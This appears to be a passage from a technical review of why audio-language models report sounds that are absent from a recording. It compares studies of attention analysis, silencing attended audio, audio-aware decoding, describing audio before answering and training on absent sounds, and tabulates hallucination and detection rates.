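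Both findings can be true. A loaded question may reduce attention to the recording throughout an answer, even if the amount of attention doesn't distinguish real sounds from invented ones within a description. The studies also used different models. The amount of attention measures how much a model draws on the recording, but not what information it gets.

Seth and colleagues' other internal measurement is harder to interpret. They report that Qwen2.5-Omni said yes with high confidence for 76.3% of plausible absent sounds and 23.7% of random ones, but it said yes to only 28.3% of plausible sounds in their main results. The first two figures add up to 100%, so they are probably each kind of sound's share of the confident false answers. That would still suggest that plausibility makes false answers more confident.

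### What the attended audio contains

Sun and colleagues found that real and invented sounds could draw attention to different parts of a recording. In the clip where Audio Flamingo 3 reported "goat baas", the model attended to different moments for the goat and for the running water, which was real. To find out what information the model had at those moments, they adapted a method called LatentLens, which translates a model's internal vectors into text:

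1. They run a large collection of audio captions through the model's own language model and store the vector it produces for each word, along with the caption.
2. For each sound in an answer, they find the three audio positions that received the most attention in each selected layer.
3. They retrieve the stored word vectors closest to the vector at each position, and read the captions they came from.
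4. A position counts as a vote for the sound if any of those captions mentions it, or a broader or narrower category of it.
5. If the sound gets too few votes, they classify it as hallucinated. For Audio Flamingo 3 on one dataset, a sound needed at least five votes out of a possible 24.

The captions retrieved for the running water supported it, but those for the goat suggested something else. A control experiment suggests that the method detects real information. With real recordings, the five nearest captions included a correct label for 64.4% of the positions tested in Audio Flamingo 3, compared with 3.0% for silence and 5.7% for randomly chosen captions.

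The next table compares this method with a detector based only on the amount of attention. A hit is a hallucinated sound that the detector flags. AudioSet Strong has detailed labels for real recordings, and DCASE2019 has mixtures of ten kinds of household sound.

| Model and dataset | Sounds labelled hallucinated | Amount of attention: precision / recall | Retrieved captions: precision / recall |
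|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, AudioSet | 38.7% | 50% / 75% | 86% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AudioSet | 31.1% | 36% / 88% | 60% / 62% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, AudioSet | 23.8% | 27% / 94% | 43% / 73% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, DCASE2019 | 2.7% | 88% / 37% | 75% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, DCASE2019 | 13.4% | 27% / 46% | 50% / 51% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, DCASE2019 | 9.0% | 64% / 29% | 56% / 52% |

On AudioSet, the amount of attention was a poor predictor of which sounds were hallucinated. For Step-Audio 2 mini, the attention detector's precision was only 27%, compared with 23.8% for flagging every sound. The detector that used retrieved captions did much better, especially for Audio Flamingo 3. Audio Flamingo 3's DCASE2019 result is weak evidence either way, because the percentages imply only 19 hallucinated sounds, of which the two detectors found seven and nine.

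These figures may be too favourable. The main text describes random samples of 500 clips, but according to the appendix, the researchers selected the test clips after inspecting the outcomes. The labels also count a misidentified sound as hallucinated, so some mismatches may be misheard sounds rather than invented ones.

### Silencing part of the recording

To test whether the attended audio mattered, Sun and colleagues silenced the ten positions that received the most attention for the goat and asked for a new description. Audio Flamingo 3 generated "A crowd of people are talking loudly with each other." This description no longer included the hallucinated goat, but it also omitted the water that was in the recording.

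This is some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If the goat had come from the text alone, silencing a small part of the recording shouldn't have removed it. But any change to the input can alter an answer, so one example proves little.

A larger experiment compared several ways of choosing which parts to silence. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of mentioned sounds that were hallucinated, and the second is coverage, the share of real sounds that the description included.

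| Part silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Step-Audio 2 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.7% / 31.8% | 30.5% / 35.5% | 19.7% / 30.5% |
| Random positions | 26.7% / 31.6% | 38.7% / 32.1% | 35.2% / 23.6% |
| Positions attended for sounds judged real | 30.1% / 29.7% | 43.0% / 31.4% | 40.5% / 21.5% |
| Positions attended for sounds judged hallucinated | 16.8% / 33.5% | 23.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 27.8% |
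| The same, but sparing positions attended for real sounds | 14.9% / 34.1% | 21.4% / 38.6% | 19.4% / 27.8% |

Silencing random positions made hallucination worse, so generating a new answer can't by itself explain the improvement in the last two rows. For Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, something in the silenced stretches seems to have prompted many of the false reports. The models may have mistaken a real sound there for another, or given a likely name to one they couldn't identify.

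The loss of the water sound is also unusual. Coverage rose slightly for these two models, even without any effort to protect real sounds. Step-Audio 2 mini was the exception, losing some real sounds while hallucinating almost as much as before.

The third row supports the hypothesis better. When the models no longer had the audio that supported their correct reports, the hallucinated share rose sharply, as we would expect if models rely on the language prior when evidence is missing.

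The rates depend heavily on how the researchers matched labels. For the same Audio Flamingo 3 answers, the hallucinated share was 14.9% when both broader and narrower labels counted as matches, but up to 36.0% when only one kind did.

### Subtracting the answer given to silence

Audio-aware decoding, the method that Hsu and colleagues tested on yes/no questions, tries to reduce the influence of text directly by comparing the model's predictions for the recording with its predictions for silence. It combines the two sets of next-token scores, called logits, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

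$$P = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{recording}} - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{silence}}\big]$$

The strength $\alpha$ controls how much of the silent answer to subtract. Suppose someone asks whether there is a seagull in the ocean clip, and the model gives these invented scores:

| Token | With recording | With silence | Combined, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 3 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 |
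| no | 1 | 0 | 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 |

The probability of "yes" is 73% with the recording alone and 27% after the subtraction. The recording had already moved the model towards "no", but not enough to overcome its bias towards "yes".

The method can also amount to nothing more than a higher threshold. Let $m$ be the lead of "yes" over "no". The combined lead is

$$m_{\text{combined}} = m_{\text{recording}} + \alpha\,(m_{\text{recording}} - m_{\text{silence}})$$

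If "yes" led "no" by 3 for every sound when the input was silent, then at $\alpha = 1$ the model would answer yes whenever the lead with the recording was above 1.5 instead of above 0. That would reduce yes-bias but leave sensitivity unchanged. Sensitivity can improve only if the lead under silence varies between sounds, for instance because the model assigns a higher probability to speech than to a sewing machine.

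Hsu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for Qwen2-Audio on randomly chosen absent sounds. They report accuracy and the share of yes answers, from which we can calculate the rest:

| $\alpha$ | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 73.2% | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 50.5% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 1.0 | 85.8% | 33.4% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 76.1% | 22.7% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
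| 2.0 | 62.8% | 15.2% | 1.4 | +0.4 |

The first step is a real improvement, because the model wrongly reported far fewer absent sounds and kept almost all its correct "yes" answers. Further steps barely change sensitivity and mostly make the model more likely to answer "no".

There was no such improvement when the absent sounds were plausible. At $\alpha = 1$, Qwen2-Audio's false-positive rate fell from 79% to 58%, but its true-positive rate also fell, from 73% to 50%. SALMONN-7B's false-positive rate fell from 77% to 57%, and its true-positive rate from 79% to 53%. Both models simply answered "no" more often, whether or not the sound was present, although faulty labels in this question set may hide some real gain.

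### Audio-aware decoding on open questions

Soi and colleagues tried audio-aware decoding and three related methods on MISHAP-Bench. One subtracts the scores the model gives when it hears a noisy recording. Another subtracts the scores the model gives when told to ignore the audio, but only when the model is uncertain. The third subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer. The table shows hallucination rates over all questions, including those about world knowledge.

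| Model | No correction | Audio-aware decoding | Noisy recording | "Ignore Audio" | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 32.8% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2% | 48.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
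| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3% | 43.6% | 61.9% | 68.3% | 60.1% |

Audio-aware decoding reduced the overall rate for every model, by 17.7 percentage points for Kimi-Audio and Covo-Audio, by even more for MiMo-Audio, and by almost nothing for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell from 37.2% to 25.2% on questions about what is in a speech clip, but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% on the same kind of question about environmental sound.

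The weak results for noisy recordings are surprising because, with the settings that Soi and colleagues give, the comparison recording is almost pure noise, with only about 0.5% of the original signal's amplitude left. If only removing the influence of text mattered, subtracting the answer to noise should work about as well as subtracting the answer to no audio. But noise can itself change a model's answer. Soi and colleagues also added the prompt "Focus on the given audio" for audio-aware decoding, which may account for some of its advantage.

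A model that had only become more likely to deny sounds would do better on questions about absent sounds and worse on questions that wrongly deny a real sound. Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 improved on both. Kimi-Audio's error rate fell from 51.7% to 42.0% on absent sounds and from 45.2% to 31.5% on wrongly denied ones. Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 49.6% to 38.4% on absent sounds but rose slightly, from 44.0% to 45.3%, on wrongly denied ones.

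Simple denial therefore can't explain Kimi-Audio's improvement, but greater caution might. The judge counts "I cannot tell" as grounded, so a model that abstained more would score better on both types. Kimi-Audio's hallucination rate also fell from 43.3% to 24.4% on world-knowledge questions, whose answers aren't in the recording. It's not obvious why a method that worked only by giving the recording more influence would help there.

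Sun and colleagues' tests on plain descriptions avoid this problem because they measure coverage. With audio-aware decoding, the share of mentioned sounds that were hallucinated fell from 22.7% to 20.6% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.5% to 28.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni, while coverage rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points. For Step-Audio 2 mini, hallucination rose slightly and coverage fell. The improvement in the first two models seems real, but most of their hallucinated sounds remained.

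### Describing or reasoning before answering

A simpler approach is to have the model write about the recording before it answers. In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) asked models to describe a clip, then asked a yes/no question about it in the same conversation. They built each test pair by mixing short sounds into a background recording, then leaving one of those sounds out of the second version. The right answer to the same question was therefore yes for the first version and no for the second.

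The table shows results for five of the models, all now outdated. The original method's results are on the left of each arrow. The true-positive rates and $d'$ are calculated from the published scores for pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 56.6% → 67.4% | 97% → 80% | 84% → 47% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.4% → 67.1% | 99% → 74% | 89% → 42% | 1.2 → 0.8 |
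| SALMONN-7B | 53.9% → 62.0% | 96% → 63% | 89% → 40% | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| SALMONN-13B | 59.5% → 65.1% | 94% → 45% | 77% → 17% | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.1% → 45.3% | 44% → 4% | 35% → 3% | 0.2 → 0.1 |

Kuan and Lee conclude that describing the audio first significantly improves performance. Accuracy rose for the first four models, but they had started with such a strong yes-bias that almost any shift towards no would have raised it. Their sensitivity didn't improve, though the fall in Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity is uncertain because its initial true-positive rate is so close to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash already answered no more often than yes, and describing the audio first made it answer no to nearly every question.

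Putting the sound's name in quotation marks lowered Qwen2-Audio's false-positive rate from 89% to 66%. Such a superficial change can affect how readily a model says yes, so fewer false alarms after a model describes the audio isn't good evidence that it made better use of the audio. The description can also contain invented sounds. When Kuan and Lee gave models silence, one answer described a car door closing nearby.

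Seth and colleagues tried a more general prompt, "Let's think step by step", on Qwen2.5-Omni. For random absent sounds, it reduced false yes answers to direct questions from 23.6% to 13.6%. But when the question presupposed the sound, the share of answers that accepted it rose from 68.7% to 82.9%. For plausible absent sounds, the first rate fell from 28.3% to 21.6% and the second rose from 79.2% to 86.9%.

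A general shift towards answering "no" can't explain this pattern, because acceptance rose when the question took the sound for granted. One explanation is that a longer answer adds text that builds on the premise, and each new sentence makes the premise harder to reject. That would support the hypothesis. The lower rates on direct questions could still come from a stronger tendency to answer "no", since the test has no questions about sounds that are present.

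### Training models on absent sounds

Training captions rarely mention absent sounds, which may be one source of yes-bias. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, addressed this with a method called LISTEN. They gave the text model Llama 3.1 8B a clip's caption and asked it to list absent sounds. For "A woman talks nearby as water pours", it listed a passing car, birdsong and a barking dog. They then used these lists and descriptions of the sounds present to train a system that received the recording instead of the caption.

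In one experiment, the audio encoder and the language model were kept fixed, and only the connector between them was trained. One version was trained on examples describing both present and absent sounds, and a comparison version on the same number of examples, all describing present sounds. Accuracy on yes/no questions was 77.5% for the first version and 66.3% for the comparison version.

This looks like a real gain in sensitivity. If half the questions were about sounds that were present, which is consistent with the published F1 scores, the true-positive rate was about 91% in both versions, while the false-positive rate fell from about 58% to 36%. That would raise $d'$ from 1.1 to 1.7.

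The language model was identical in both versions, so the improvement can't have come from a weaker language prior. The connector seems to have learned to pass on information that made absent sounds easier to reject. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model already had the information but relied on text instead.

The source of the training text also affected the results. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the examples of present and absent sounds, accuracy was only 52.6%. A version trained on the original captions answered yes to 99.1% of questions, which supports the idea that caption training can produce yes-bias.

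Preference training is a more direct way to discourage false answers. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely to give the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Seth and colleagues built 120,000 such pairs and trained Qwen2.5-Omni on them. The table shows how often the model accepted absent sounds as present when the questions were typed.

| Question | Before training | After training |
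|---|---|---|
| Random sound, direct | 23.6% | 13.9% |
| Random sound, presupposing | 68.7% | 39.0% |
| Plausible sound, direct | 28.3% | 33.2% |
| Plausible sound, presupposing | 79.2% | 40.2% |

The training sharply reduced acceptance of false premises. It doesn't seem to have made the model answer no to everything, because the model wrongly answered yes more often to direct questions about plausible sounds. But it may have learned to reject the premise of any question that resembles the training examples, even when the sound is present. Seth and colleagues included questions about real sounds in the training data to prevent this. They say the method introduces no "rejection bias", but they report no test results for sounds that are present.

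Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on pairs of correct and rejected answers, making the rejected ones deliberately hard to tell from the correct ones. GPT-4o wrote fluent answers that contradicted a clip's caption, for example by adding a sound or reversing the order of two events, and volunteers chose the most representative. After training, the model's error rate for false or misidentified sounds fell from 70.6% to 64.1%. Its omission rate also fell, from 70.6% to 53.8%, so it wasn't avoiding mistakes by mentioning fewer sounds.

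Some of this gain may come from vocabulary rather than better use of the recording. The preferred answers came from captions in the AudioTime dataset, as did the test's reference captions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can reject correct synonyms. In one case it marked "people laughing" as both an omission and a false sound because the caption said "chuckle or chortle". A model that learned to write like the captions would avoid these penalties. On four public benchmarks with other scoring methods, accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

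### How far the hypothesis holds

There is good evidence that text outweighs the recording when a question presupposes a sound or when the sound doesn't belong in the scene. In these cases, models often have enough information to reject the sound. They deny it when asked directly, or their scores with and without the recording differ in a way that their answers didn't show.

The hypothesis explains less about plausible sounds and free descriptions. If a model can't tell whether there is a gull among the waves, giving the recording more weight won't help. On plausible sounds, audio-aware decoding removed correct yes answers about as often as false ones. The gain from LISTEN and the effect of silencing particular moments also suggest that the model has weak or ambiguous information about the sound. The model may then rely on text to name a sound it has only half recognised.

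None of these studies changed the amount of attention directly, so they can't show whether low attention causes false answers or merely accompanies them. Researchers could test this better by raising or lowering attention to the audio while asking the model direct and presupposing questions about the same sound, in recordings with and without it. If text is the main problem, more attention to the audio should make the model reject absent sounds in presupposing questions while still accepting real ones.
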